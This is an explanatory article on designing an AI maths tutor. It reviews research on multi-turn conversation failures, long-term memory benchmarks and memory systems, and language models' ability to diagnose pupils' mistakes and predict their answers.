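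Suppose three sessions remain before the exam, and three skills matter: mixed numbers, ratio and percentages. Each is known or unknown, so there are eight possible states. The tutor is sure that Ruth doesn't yet know ratio or percentages. It gave her a reminder about mixed numbers some weeks ago and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she still knows them. The other numbers are also invented:

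- A lesson on mixed numbers works 90 per cent of the time if she has forgotten them.
- A lesson on ratio works 80 per cent of the time if she knows mixed numbers, and 20 per cent if she doesn't.
- A lesson on percentages works 80 per cent of the time if she knows ratio, and never if she doesn't.
- The exam gives 50 marks for ratio, 50 for percentages and none for mixed numbers alone.

If she remembers mixed numbers and the tutor teaches them anyway, followed by ratio and percentages, she learns ratio with a probability of 0.8 and percentages with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Her expected score is 40 + 32 = 72 marks. The same method gives the scores for other plans, if the tutor learns nothing more about her along the way:

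| Plan for the three sessions | If she remembers mixed numbers | If she has forgotten them | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed numbers, ratio, percentages | 72.0 | 66.6 | 69.3 |
| Ratio, ratio, percentages | 86.4 | 32.4 | 59.4 |
| Ratio, percentages, ratio | 80.0 | 26.0 | 53.0 |

A tutor that always picks the lesson with the largest immediate effect on her score follows the last plan. It never teaches mixed numbers, because learning them does not raise her score by itself. The agents in the database fell into the same kind of trap.

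The tutor can do better by asking a question first. Suppose it sets Ruth one conversion, with the slip rate of 10 per cent and guess rate of 20 per cent used earlier. If she gets it right, the chance that she remembers mixed numbers rises to 82 per cent, and the tutor should start with ratio and teach it twice. If she gets it wrong, the chance falls to 11 per cent, and the tutor should start with mixed numbers. Asking first raises her expected score from 69.3 to 72.4 marks, although she learns nothing from the question. An ordinary classical planner would not include the question, because it treats the state as already known.

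The exact calculation soon becomes impractical. With 30 skills there are more than a billion states. Even with three possible lessons and two possible results from each, eleven sessions can go about 363 million ways. A practical tutor would have to look a few lessons ahead, teach one and plan again, as FLARE does.

A language model might help most by supplying the numbers, since it has read a great deal about how children learn fractions. But the best plan can depend on a number that is hard to guess. If a lesson on ratio works 50 per cent of the time without mixed numbers, instead of 20 per cent, teaching ratio twice overtakes starting with mixed numbers, with an average score of 77.0 against 70.7. Ruth sits the exam once, and her result can't show which of the tutor's assumptions was wrong. Developers would have to estimate such numbers from many other pupils, ideally in trials that vary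 the order of their problems.

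## Whether models keep hold of what was said in earlier turns and sessions

A tutor can plan only from what it knows about Ruth, and she rarely says everything in one message. In session 20 she might begin with "I don't get the recipe one." In her next message she says the recipe needs 1/2 cup of milk and 1/3 cup of water, and a little later she adds that she got 2/5 of a cup altogether. By then the tutor may be explaining how to find the numbers in a word problem, but it should drop that explanation because her answer shows her old misconception. Models often fail to make this kind of change, even in conversations far too short to fill a context window.

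### The same problem, whole or in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 tasks from existing tests into small pieces of information. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready, then adds one fact per message. If the melting comes last, a model that answers before then will probably say three hours.

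The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task, from writing code to summarising documents. Scores were 39 per cent lower on average when the details came in pieces. On school mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 90.2 to 64.3 per cent and GPT-4.1 from 91.7 to 70.7. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the others. Newer models have replaced all of these, but studies from 2026 still find the problem.

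Models kept 95 per cent of their original score when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the loss.

Laban and colleagues mainly blame premature answers. The models guessed at missing facts, offered a complete solution too early, and then built on it. A wrong early answer was not penalized in itself, because the conversation continued until the model was right or the user had no more facts to give, so the harm came from its effect on later answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Long replies made matters worse because they contained more assumptions, and the reasoning models' replies were a third longer than the others'.

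The results also became much less predictable. Each model attempted each task ten times. Scores near the top of its range fell by only 16 per cent, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points. A developer who tries a lesson once and sees it go well has therefore learned little about how it will go for the next child.

Restating the facts only partly restored GPT-4o's score. On four of the tasks, it scored 90.9 when given the facts as a list and 59.1 when given them over a conversation. When the user ended the conversation by repeating every fact, it scored 76.6. That last message contained the same facts as the list, so the earlier conversation, including GPT-4o's own replies, probably caused the remaining 14-point gap.

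### What a model's own replies do to the next one

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested whether models need their earlier replies in the conversation history. They ran GPT-5.2 and three open models (Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output) on real chatbot conversations. They shortened the history in several ways and had GPT-5 compare each new reply with one based on the full history.

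Replacing every earlier reply with a one-sentence summary worked best. It often produced better replies than the full history did, while using about an eighth of the text. Keeping only the last exchange was often as good as keeping everything, but deleting the whole history made replies much worse.

One reason is that 36.4 per cent of the users' later messages made sense on their own. That share is probably lower in tutoring, where a child's next message is often just "why?"

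When the researchers removed a model's own replies from the split mathematics problems and kept only the user's messages, the model recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the original failures, the model had invented a detail early on and kept using it. In another, it had made a reasoning mistake and carried it forward until it declared the problem impossible.

In ordinary conversations, models also carry over errors or habits from their earlier replies. In one case, a user who had received code for one way of grouping data asked for a different method, and the model kept a setting from the old code that caused a bug. An automated check found this kind of carry-over in 14.3 per cent of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and in 59 of 150 conversations.

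Huang and colleagues then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and retested 96 of these cases. None of the carried-over errors came back, so they concluded that the content of the replies had caused them, not just the length of the context. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can hardly repeat an error from a reply that has been removed, and some of the errors might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway. The most telling detail is that GPT-5.2 once apologised for the filler, which it called "unrelated garbage text", as if it had written it.

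Ruth's tutor should be able to abandon a summary such as "explained how to find the numbers in a word problem" more easily than three paragraphs of explanation. But if she writes "I don't get your second step", the tutor needs the original reply.

### Searching at every turn

A tutor that searches Ruth's records can look up what it needs after each message, which might make it less exposed to this problem. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested this in September with 750 questions that require linking several facts. They gave each question whole or as a series of clues, and tried seven ways of searching a collection of documents. The ten models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 5.6 Luna, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B, and five Qwen models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

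Answers scored 11.7 per cent lower with clues than with whole questions when the search used all the user's messages so far, and 16.3 per cent lower when it used only the latest one. The loss is smaller than the 39 per cent in the earlier study, but the tasks and scoring differ too much for this to show progress. The loss also varied a lot between models. On a 100-point scale based on word overlap with the correct answer, Luna scored highest under both conditions but lost 5.4 points, while Gemma 4 lost only 0.7.

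Some of the loss came from the search. People describe things loosely in conversation, so a clue might refer to a show's creator as the person who voices a certain cartoon character. A keyword search lost 11.7 points from such rewording alone. Three methods that first had a language model pick out names or key terms lost only 1.4 to 2.8 points. With those methods, repeating the earlier clues could bring scores back to the level reached with the whole question.

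The rest of the loss came from the models. Handa and Azad found that even when the search had returned every supporting passage for both versions of a question, the answers were 11.6 points worse for the version given as clues. So Ruth's tutor could have session 4 in its context and still not connect it with the 2/5 she mentioned a few messages ago.

### Three tests of memory across sessions

Ruth's tutor also has to remember what was said weeks earlier. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about simulated chat histories with an assistant. In the shorter version, each history has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens, roughly half the length of Ruth's course. To answer one question, "Which seeds were started first, the tomatoes or the marigolds?", the assistant has to find two remarks and compare their dates. Other questions are about a single detail, a fact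 that has changed, or something the user never mentioned. For the last kind, the assistant should say it doesn't know.

Users in these histories often reveal facts in passing. Someone with a new car may just ask about insurance. Similarly, Ruth might reveal her new goal by asking whether the entrance exam allows calculators.

In 2024, GPT-4o answered 87.0 per cent of the questions correctly when it received only the relevant sessions, but 60.6 per cent when it received the whole history. That August, Wu and colleagues also tested ChatGPT's own memory feature on much shorter histories. It usually recorded a fact straight away, but often lost it later when condensing its notes. Since then, a much smaller model with a good search system has reached 78.0 per cent on the benchmark.

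*From Tools to Teammates* (Rakotonirina, Hamdy and colleagues, 2025) introduced MemoryCode, which tests whether a model remembers to follow a rule without being reminded. A mentor trains a new programmer over as many as 100 sessions, with plenty of office talk in between. In one history, the mentor says that variable names must end in "_n" and in the next session changes this to "_z". Later, the model has to write a function that checks whether a text is a palindrome. The request doesn't mention variable names, and GPT-4o used the old ending.

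GPT-4o followed about 90 per cent of the rules when it saw them one at a time, but only 30 per cent in histories of more than 15 sessions. Average scores across all the models tested fell the more times a rule changed. To find out why, Rakotonirina and colleagues gave another model, Command R+, only the rules and their changes, without the office talk. It did only slightly better, so its main problem was working out which rule still applied. These models all date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better, since frontier models did well on simple replacements in the November 2026 state-tracking benchmark.

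Memora, presented in *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026), is the hardest of the three tests. It simulates a user's conversations over a week, a month or three months, and tests how well the assistant remembers, recommends and reasons. For example, a user who once enjoyed Christopher Nolan's films grows bored of them and later asks what to watch. The assistant would do well to suggest *The Grand Budapest Hotel* rather than another Nolan film.

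Memora also takes off marks for outdated information. For each question,

score = max(0, *P* − *λ*(1 − *A*))

where *P* is the share of the required current facts that the answer includes, *A* is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and *λ* is the share of all these checks that concern outdated facts. Suppose someone asks the tutor what Ruth is preparing for, and it replies that she has a school test and an entrance exam. There is one current fact and one outdated fact, so *P* is 1, *A* is 0 and *λ* is 0.5, and the score is 0.5. LongMemEval would give full marks, because it accepts an old fact alongside the new one.

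The table shows some of the scores, out of 100, for the one-week histories. The three language models, with reasoning turned on, read as much of the history as fit in their context windows. The other three are memory systems that used the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini to write their answers.

| System | Remembering | Recommending | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.7 | 53.4 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.6 | 52.4 | 4.0 |
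| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 21.0 | 43.4 | 6.0 |
| A-Mem | 71.8 | 35.0 | 2.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 | 48.9 | 30.0 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 | 52.6 | 16.0 |

The memory systems remembered much better, despite using a weaker model. This is good evidence for keeping memory outside the model, at least for recalling facts. Nothing did well at reasoning, which usually meant combining many entries, such as a month's spending on food. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 reasoning errors by the best memory system, and in all of them it had failed to retrieve some entries it needed. When asked about a budget, it might say the user was within it without working out how much was left.

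On the three-month histories, A-Mem's remembering score fell to 40.8 and LangMem's reasoning score fell to 11.0. But those histories have about 2,000 sessions, more than 20 a day. Even the one-week histories average 155 sessions, over four times as many as Ruth has in her whole course, so her tutor has an easier task.

### Why a changed fact is harder than an old one

The tutor needs to find one passage to recall how Ruth did in session 9. But to state her current goal in session 30, it has to find her statements about her goals, put them in order, and ignore all but the latest.

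When a student's goal changes, the old statements about it usually outnumber the new one. Suppose she mentioned a school test in eight of the first 24 sessions and an entrance exam only in session 25. A search for what she is studying for could return all nine passages, eight of them outdated. A search that ranks passages by similarity of meaning ignores their dates, so the right passage may not come first.

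An outdated fact is even harder to handle when nothing replaces it. If Ruth had said only that she wasn't taking the school test any more, there would be no new goal to find. The tutor would have to notice that this one remark cancels eight others, and leave the school test out of its plans even though the test still appears throughout her history.

Memory systems often use outdated information. In Memora, outdated preferences caused 16 of the 25 recommendation errors that the researchers examined. One user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, but the system recommended a historical biography. The problem grew as the memory stores filled up. Out of a possible 300 points across the three tasks, the six memory systems lost an average of 18.2 points for using outdated information over one week and 29.5 over three months.

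### Memory stores against the original transcripts

The October 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues also shows how far the six memory systems fell behind a plain search of the original messages. This search indexes every message, finds the ten most similar to the question, and gives them to a model with their dates. The researchers tested it with two embedding models, a small one from 2021 and a stronger one from 2025. The tests used LongMemEval-S, the shorter version of LongMemEval, and BEAM-100K, which asks 20 questions about each of 20 long conversations and gives partial credit.

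| Method | LongMemEval-S (%) | BEAM-100K (%) | Minutes to build the store for one LongMemEval history |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages, stronger search | 78.0 | 56.0 | 0 |
| User's messages only, stronger search | 72.0 | 55.9 | 0 |
| User's messages only, older search | 65.6 | 54.8 | 0 |
| All messages, older search | 63.2 | 56.2 | 0 |
| LightMem | 64.0 | 51.5 | 6 |
| HyperMem | 61.8 | 40.1 | 88 |
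| Mem0 (2025 design) | 57.0 | 42.7 | 42 |
| MemoryBank | 56.2 | 53.9 | 8 |
| A-Mem | 47.4 | 33.5 | 215 |
| SimpleMem | 46.4 | 29.0 | 24 |
| Whole history in context | 22.2 | 24.4 | 0 |

On LongMemEval-S, the best plain search beat the best memory system by 14 points. Most of that lead came from a stronger embedding model. With an older model, which LightMem also used, the best plain search led by only 1.6 points.

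To make the comparison fairer, Zhou and colleagues tested every method with eight kinds of search and eight limits on how much text was retrieved. Plain search still did best overall. The memory systems were most competitive when the model writing the answers was very small or could read only a few hundred tokens. A tutor running on a cheap tablet might therefore gain more from a memory system than one using a frontier model.

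When all methods used the same search and up to 1,000 tokens of retrieved text, the best plain search correctly answered 88.9 per cent of LongMemEval-S's questions about changed facts, compared with 79.2 per cent for the best memory system. Memory systems are supposed to be good at these questions because they can update their entries. Plain search also scored lower on these questions than on those about something the user had said in a single session, where it scored 98.4 per cent.

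Memory systems did better than plain search at recognising when the history didn't contain an answer. The best one scored 76.7 per cent on such questions, against 70.0 for search. That is only two more questions out of 30, but the lead was larger on BEAM-100K, at 76.2 per cent to 61.2. This could matter if a parent asks how Ruth did on decimals, which she has never studied.

The results may be unfair to some of the memory systems, since the quality of a store depends on the model that writes it. Mem0's score on BEAM-100K rose from 42.7 to 54.2 when GPT-4o mini wrote its entries instead of an open Qwen model. That was still below the best plain search, and the other systems' scores changed much less. Mem0 has also redesigned its system since the version used in these tests.

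### Information lost in writing, or missed in the search

To separate information lost in writing from information missed in the search, Zhou and colleagues skipped the search and gave the answering model the right entries directly. In this oracle test, on BEAM-100K, the model scored 77.7 per cent with the original messages. With the systems' entries, it scored as follows:

- MemoryBank: 79.5
- A-Mem: 78.8
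- LightMem: 68.5
- SimpleMem: 62.1
- Mem0: 59.1
- HyperMem: 55.0

MemoryBank and A-Mem keep the original words alongside their summaries or keywords, which probably explains why they lost so little. The other four mainly store extracted facts, and some of what they left out mattered later.

Real searches still missed much of what MemoryBank, A-Mem and the original transcripts contained, so keeping everything isn't enough. Searching less text can even help. In the oracle test, using only the user's messages scored 4.4 points lower than using all the messages, because some answers depend on what the assistant said. With a real search, using only the user's messages scored higher on average, perhaps because the assistant's long replies made the relevant text harder to find.

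### Whether frontier models need the search

Giving the model the whole history produced the worst score in the comparison, 22.2 per cent, but this may reflect the model more than the method. The main answering model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters that answered without a separate reasoning stage. Two years earlier, GPT-4o had scored 60.6 per cent on the same benchmark with whole histories. The researchers also capped the history at 100,000 tokens, dropping the oldest messages first, but this removed only about an eighth of a typical history, too little to explain the low score.

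There is still some reason to expect selection to help stronger models. Wu and colleagues let GPT-4o search histories of 1.5 million tokens, and it answered 72.0 per cent of the questions correctly. When it was given much shorter histories in full, it answered at most 64.0 per cent correctly. Newer models handle long contexts better, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also remembered poorly in Memora, where they had no search.

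The best plain search also used far fewer tokens, about 1,800 per question compared with 95,700 for the whole history, and the model answered in about one second instead of nine. Before choosing a design, a developer should test both methods on the model the tutor will use.

### A memory for Ruth's tutor

Within a lesson, the biggest danger is that the tutor explains too soon. When Ruth writes "I don't get the recipe one", the tutor should ask to see her working before diagnosing the problem. If her later messages contradict its first idea, the software can start a new request that lists what she has said, summarises each of the tutor's replies in one sentence, and includes the last exchange in full. This is close to the single list on which models kept 95 per cent of their score. Nobody has tested this combination with children, who may also tire of questions faster than a simulated user.

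The student's entrance exam belongs in a short list of current facts that appears in every prompt, with the date it replaced the school test. Her mother's instructions belong there too. If her mother bans calculators in week 2 and allows them in week 6, nothing in a percentages problem would prompt a search for either message. A program can build the list from the dated entries and show only the latest value of each fact, so the model doesn't have to choose between old and new values.

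For everything else, the tutor should keep and search the full transcripts, even if it also writes summaries. Searching Ruth's messages separately from its own would help it find what she did without sifting through its long explanations. It can search those explanations when it needs to know what it has already tried. Even when it finds session 4, it still has to infer why the mistake came back. LongTutor tests this kind of diagnosis on real pupils' records.

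Answering some questions requires every relevant session, and a search that returns ten messages may leave some out. If Ruth's mother asks how many conversions Ruth has got right since September, a program should count them from the stored answers. If the records don't contain the answer, the tutor should say so, and it can usually find out by setting Ruth a problem.

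## Whether models can turn a learner's history into a diagnosis and a lesson

Suppose the tutor has session 4 in its context when Ruth writes 2/5 in session 20. It still has to decide whether she has gone back to her old misconception, forgotten the method, made an arithmetic slip, or failed to see that the recipe is a fractions problem. LongTutor, the benchmark with the log and the stairs, tests whether models can make this kind of decision from a long record. Other studies test whether a model can use the record to predict if a student will get her next problem right, which is a narrower task and easier to mark.

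### A thousand mistakes to explain

Li and colleagues randomly picked 1,000 practice histories of real primary-school pupils in China, each with more than 200 answers spread over more than a week. Each history ends with a problem the child got wrong. Two education specialists independently chose one of four explanations for the mistake, and a third settled their disagreements. Each explanation has a matching teaching method.

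| Diagnosis | What went wrong | Matching response |
|---|---|---|
| Recall failure | The child once knew a fact or formula but can't bring it to mind | Have the child try to recall it |
| Conceptual gap | The child misunderstands the idea | Explain the idea |
| Procedural error | The child understands the idea but goes wrong in the steps | Work through the steps |
| Transfer deficit | The child can use the idea, but not in this new setting | Compare the problem with one the child has solved |

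The two specialists agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A model does three tasks for each case, and the stairs example shows how they relate. The child counts the cuts in the log correctly on 11 October but gets the flights of stairs wrong on 22 October.

The model first answers questions about the record, such as what the problem on 11 October was, or how many problems of that kind the child solved that day. Some questions have a false premise, such as what the child scored on a test that never took place, and the right answer is "unknown". The model then chooses a diagnosis. The child could count the gaps between sections of a log but not between floors, so the specialists diagnosed a transfer deficit.

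Finally, the model writes a reply to the child. Li and colleagues contrast a reply that gives a formula, the last floor minus the first, with one that compares the stairs to the log. The second is better because it uses something this child has already done. But both replies also give the answer, four, which leaves the child little to work out. A tutor could instead ask how many cuts the log needed, and then what on the stairs corresponds to a cut.

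The records contain the text of each problem, its topic, the time, and whether the child was right, but not what the child wrote. Ruth's 2/5 would appear only as "wrong", and a model couldn't tell that she had added the tops together and the bottoms together. A real tutor can see what the child wrote, and so has better evidence than any model had in this test.

### Finding facts and explaining mistakes

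Each model read the child's latest 100 records. The table gives the results for six of the 19 models, all as percentages except macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100.

| Model | Single facts | Combining records | False premises | Diagnosis, accuracy | Diagnosis, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0 | 62.8 | 87.0 | 42.0 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5 | 93.4 | 31.2 | 79.0 | 40.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.0 | 27.8 | 82.2 | 47.4 | 29.4 |
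| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.6 | 57.8 | 84.4 | 46.2 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.2 | 34.8 | 78.6 | 26.2 | 24.7 |
| EduChat-7B | 49.4 | 7.2 | 17.4 | 49.4 | 13.8 |

The best models could look up almost any single fact, but they did much worse when they had to combine records, which often meant only counting them.

Diagnosis needs two measures because some diagnoses are much more common than others. A model's F1 for one diagnosis is high only if the model finds most of the true cases and is usually right when it gives that diagnosis. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all four diagnoses, so a rare diagnosis counts as much as a common one.

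In Li and colleagues' chart, 50.6 per cent of the mistakes were procedural errors, 21.2 per cent recall failures, 18.0 per cent conceptual gaps and 10.2 per cent transfer deficits. The chart's caption lists transfer deficits as one of the two most common kinds, but this must be a mistake. The main text lists procedural errors and recall failures, and the appendix supports this with counts for 500 cases: 251 procedural errors, 104 recall failures, 87 conceptual gaps and 58 transfer deficits.

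A program that always answered "procedural error" would therefore be right 50.6 per cent of the time. Its F1 for procedural errors would be

2 × 0.506 × 1 / (0.506 + 1) = 0.672

and its F1 for the other three would be zero, so its macro-F1 would be 16.8. None of the 19 models matched its accuracy. EduChat-7B, a small model built for education, came closest at 49.4 per cent, but its macro-F1 of 13.8 suggests that it was doing much the same thing as the program.

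The better models look stronger on macro-F1. Random guessing that picks each diagnosis as often as it actually occurs scores about 25. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored clearly higher, at 39.7, so it got some useful information from the records. Gemini 2.5 Flash did only slightly better than guessing, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did no better.

The models also made different mistakes. A DeepSeek model diagnosed 202 transfer deficits, compared with the specialists' 58. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model, diagnosed 325 conceptual gaps, compared with the specialists' 87, and never diagnosed forgetting. Some of the stronger models had trouble identifying forgetting too. A tutor with this weakness could mistake Ruth's forgotten conversions in session 22 for a conceptual gap and reteach her the whole topic.

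### What the model has to work from

Li and colleagues then changed the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The evidence score is the average over the three kinds of question. A second model rated the teaching from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Evidence | Diagnosis, macro-F1 | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 100 records | 79.3 | 28.1 | 3.88 |
| Latest 20 records | 47.3 | 27.0 | 4.00 |
| The 20 records most similar to the problem | 74.2 | 21.4 | 3.3 |
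| Up to 100 records on the same topic | 87.9 | 32.3 | 3.90 |
| Latest 100, with statistics | 79.2 | 49.2 | 3.90 |
| Latest 100, with teaching instructions | 78.0 | 28.7 | 4.63 |

Adding a few statistics improved diagnosis the most, by 21 points. These included how often the child had been right on related topics and the number of days since the last right answer. Li and colleagues conclude that models have trouble working these out from raw records. That is probably true, but the gain could have other causes.

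The prompt with the statistics also included rules for using them, which the model had to apply in order:

1. If past accuracy is high and more than four days have passed, choose recall failure.
2. If past accuracy is low or the topic is new, choose conceptual gap.
3. If accuracy is middling, the gap is short and the setting is unfamiliar, choose transfer deficit.
4. If accuracy is middling, the gap is short and the problem has several steps, choose procedural error.

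The specialists seem to have reasoned similarly. In one published case of forgetting, they cite perfect past accuracy and a gap of 16 days, which they note is more than four days. So the model may have improved because it had been told roughly how the specialists chose their labels. In addition, one of the statistics was the share of all students who got the problem wrong, which nobody could calculate from one child's history.

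The rules don't fit the stairs example. They allow a diagnosis of transfer deficit only after a short gap, but the child's last related success was eleven days earlier. Unless the child had practised something similar in between, the diagnosis would be recall failure if the log and the stairs count as one topic, and conceptual gap if they don't.

Still, models can come much closer to the specialists with this kind of help. In a separate check on 100 cases, GPT-5 received the statistics and the records on the relevant topic, and agreed with the specialists 74 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 87 per cent when Gemini 3 Flash checked and corrected GPT-5's drafts. A program could apply the four rules without a language model, and its score would be a useful baseline for both results.

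The tests with fewer records are relevant to how a tutor should search a learner's history. Keeping only the latest 20 records made many questions about the past unanswerable, but it hardly affected diagnosis and slightly improved the teaching score. Using the 20 most similar records gave worse results than the full history on all three tasks, with a diagnosis score below random guessing. Collecting up to 100 records on the same topic worked better than using either set of 20.

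So searching for similar passages may be a poor way to prepare a diagnosis, even though it works well for recalling a fact. In session 22, a similarity search might return three or four of Ruth's conversions from session 9, but the tutor needs all ten, with their dates, to see that she once knew the skill. This evidence comes from one 2025 model, so a developer would need to repeat the test on a newer one.

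### Newer models inside a tutoring system

*RegulaTutor* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same 1,000 cases. The software it describes, also called RegulaTutor, runs a language model through a series of stages. It searches the learner's history, has the model answer questions with references to particular records, and then interprets those records by fixed rules. For example, two wrong answers on the same concept count as repeated difficulty. The software turns that interpretation into instructions, such as to explain step by step and mention an earlier attempt, which the model uses to write its reply.

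The table shows each model's score alone and then with RegulaTutor. The diagnosis score here is plain accuracy, so the comparable figure is 50.6.

| Model | Evidence | Diagnosis, accuracy | Teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 20.0 → 56.2 | 29.7 → 50.8 | 2.63 → 2.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.5 → 52.3 | 48.2 → 49.1 | 3.11 → 3.33 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.4 → 75.6 | 45.5 → 37.6 | 3.41 → 3.92 |
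| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9 → 50.1 | 37.7 → 41.0 | 3.56 → 3.26 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.2 → 46.0 | 25.8 → 33.5 | 3.05 → 3.75 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.4 → 48.9 | 29.3 → 42.2 | 3.03 → 3.67 |

The average gain in diagnosis was 11.6 points, but that average counts the small Qwen model four times, once as released and once after each of three rounds of extra training. The four Qwen versions gained 21.8 points on average, while the other five models gained 3.4.

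No model working alone reached 50.6 per cent. With RegulaTutor, the four versions of Qwen scored between 49.6 and 51.6, within sampling error of the program that always answers "procedural error". They may have been giving that answer most of the time. We can't tell from the accuracies alone, but macro-F1 scores would help. Either way, a year of progress in language models has not clearly improved on the trivial baseline.

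The evidence scores aren't comparable with LongTutor's higher ones, where Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 82.3, because RegulaTutor's tests used 199 records per child instead of 100 and a different model judged the answers. Unusable outputs also counted as failures, and Kimi K3 produced 126 of them with RegulaTutor. Comparisons between rows of the table, or between a model with and without the system, are safer.

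With RegulaTutor, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on single facts fell by 57.9 points, while its score on questions with false premises rose by 33.8. Both DeepSeek models' scores moved in the same directions. One likely explanation is that the system made these models too ready to answer "unknown". A tutor with this problem would rarely invent a lesson Ruth never had, but it might deny having any record of session 4.

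Li, Han and colleagues also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with DeepTutor, the system that assembles a memory context at the start of each session. This set-up scored 48.7 on evidence and 3.89 on teaching, the model's best teaching score in any set-up. But it scored only 37.9 per cent on diagnosis, which means explaining the child's mistake. That was the model's lowest diagnosis score, about ten points below its score when working alone.

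### What the teaching scores measure

That result is odd, because a lesson is supposed to follow from a diagnosis. Li and colleagues found some evidence that it does. A model's reply scored 4.6 for teaching when it used the specialists' diagnosis and 3.9 when it used a model's diagnosis.

One of their cases shows how a wrong diagnosis can spoil a lesson. A child had solved several problems about counting paths through a map, but got one wrong when it added the rule that you can move only from a lower-numbered room to a higher-numbered one. GPT-5 mini called this a procedural error and explained the problem with directed graphs and dynamic programming, which students usually meet at university. GPT-5 identified that the child already had a suitable method. It suggested writing 1 in the first room, then filling in each later room with the sum of the values already written in the lower-numbered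 rooms next to it.

But in the other tests, teaching scores often did not rise and fall with diagnosis scores. Adding statistics and rules raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's diagnosis score by 21.1 points and its teaching score by only 0.02. RegulaTutor made Gemini 3.7 Flash's diagnoses less accurate but raised its teaching score, and had the opposite effects on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The marking scheme may explain this. The teaching score is the average of four marks that Gemini 3 Flash gave to replies in LongTutor, for use of the child's history, fit with the right strategy, coherence and suitability for the child. GPT-5 averaged 3.1 despite scoring 1.4 for its use of history, partly because it scored 4.5 for coherence. A coherent reply can therefore get a middling score even if it makes little use of the child's history.

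The teaching instructions that raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score to 4.63 closely followed the marking scheme. They told the model to cite specific evidence from the history, match its strategy to the diagnosis and keep its language simple. A developer should give a tutor instructions like these, but a model that has seen the marking scheme will score higher whether or not its lessons are better.

Li and colleagues checked the judge in two ways. On 100 replies, its overall mark was within one point of human experts' marks 92 per cent of the time. They also had GPT-5 play a student with a given diagnosis and counted how often this student solved the problem within three turns. The student succeeded 52.0 per cent of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro as tutor and 18.5 per cent with EduChat-7B. Five tutors ranked in nearly the same order on this measure as on the teaching score.

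These checks make it unlikely that the scores reflect only style. They can't show that a child would learn from the replies, because GPT-5 was simulating a student who didn't understand problems that the model itself could probably solve. The main test also ends with the tutor's first reply. After an unexplained mistake, a tutor's best reply is often to ask the child to show her working, but a test built on old records can't supply her answer.

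All 1,000 cases are in mathematics, where a slip in the steps is fairly easy to tell from a misunderstanding. The two would be harder to tell apart in an essay. Li and colleagues made another 729 cases from university online courses, but language models wrote the labels for those.

### Predicting the next answer

Researchers can check predictions of whether a child will get the next problem right against the recorded result, without expert labels or a model as judge. Knowledge-tracing programs are designed to make the same predictions, so researchers can compare language models with them.

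Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, using real answers from an online learning platform. Most of them work for Eedi, which runs a mathematics platform and would use such predictions, and one of the programs was their own. They trained the knowledge-tracing programs on 512,000 answers from 12,800 students and tested every method on 1,600 other students. For each test student, the methods saw the first ten answers, then predicted each of the next 40 from all the answers before it.

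The language models received the text of each question, the skill it tested and whether the student had got it right. They had to reply with only "Yes" or "No".

| Method | Trained on students' answers | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eedi's own knowledge-tracing program | Yes | 72.8 |
| SAKT (knowledge tracing) | Yes | 72.7 |
| DKT (knowledge tracing) | Yes | 71.8 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | Yes | 71.0 |
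| Always predicting a right answer | No | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | No | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 58.6 |
| Llama 1B | No | 33.5 |

Every method trained on students' answers beat the trivial prediction, and no other method did. Training moved Llama 1B from last place to within two points of the best program, so training seems to matter much more than the type of model. Llama's 33.5 per cent is a special case because the model often failed to reply in the required format.

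The best program was only 6.3 points better than predicting success every time. Whether a child gets a single question right depends partly on luck and attention, which no one can predict from a record.

These language models were also small or old, and they couldn't reason before they answered. A current frontier model might do much better. Cost is a weak argument against using one, at least for a single tutor. For 100,000 students with 40 predictions each, the knowledge-tracing programs cost less than $2 a year and GPT-4o mini cost about $2,300, or about two cents per student.

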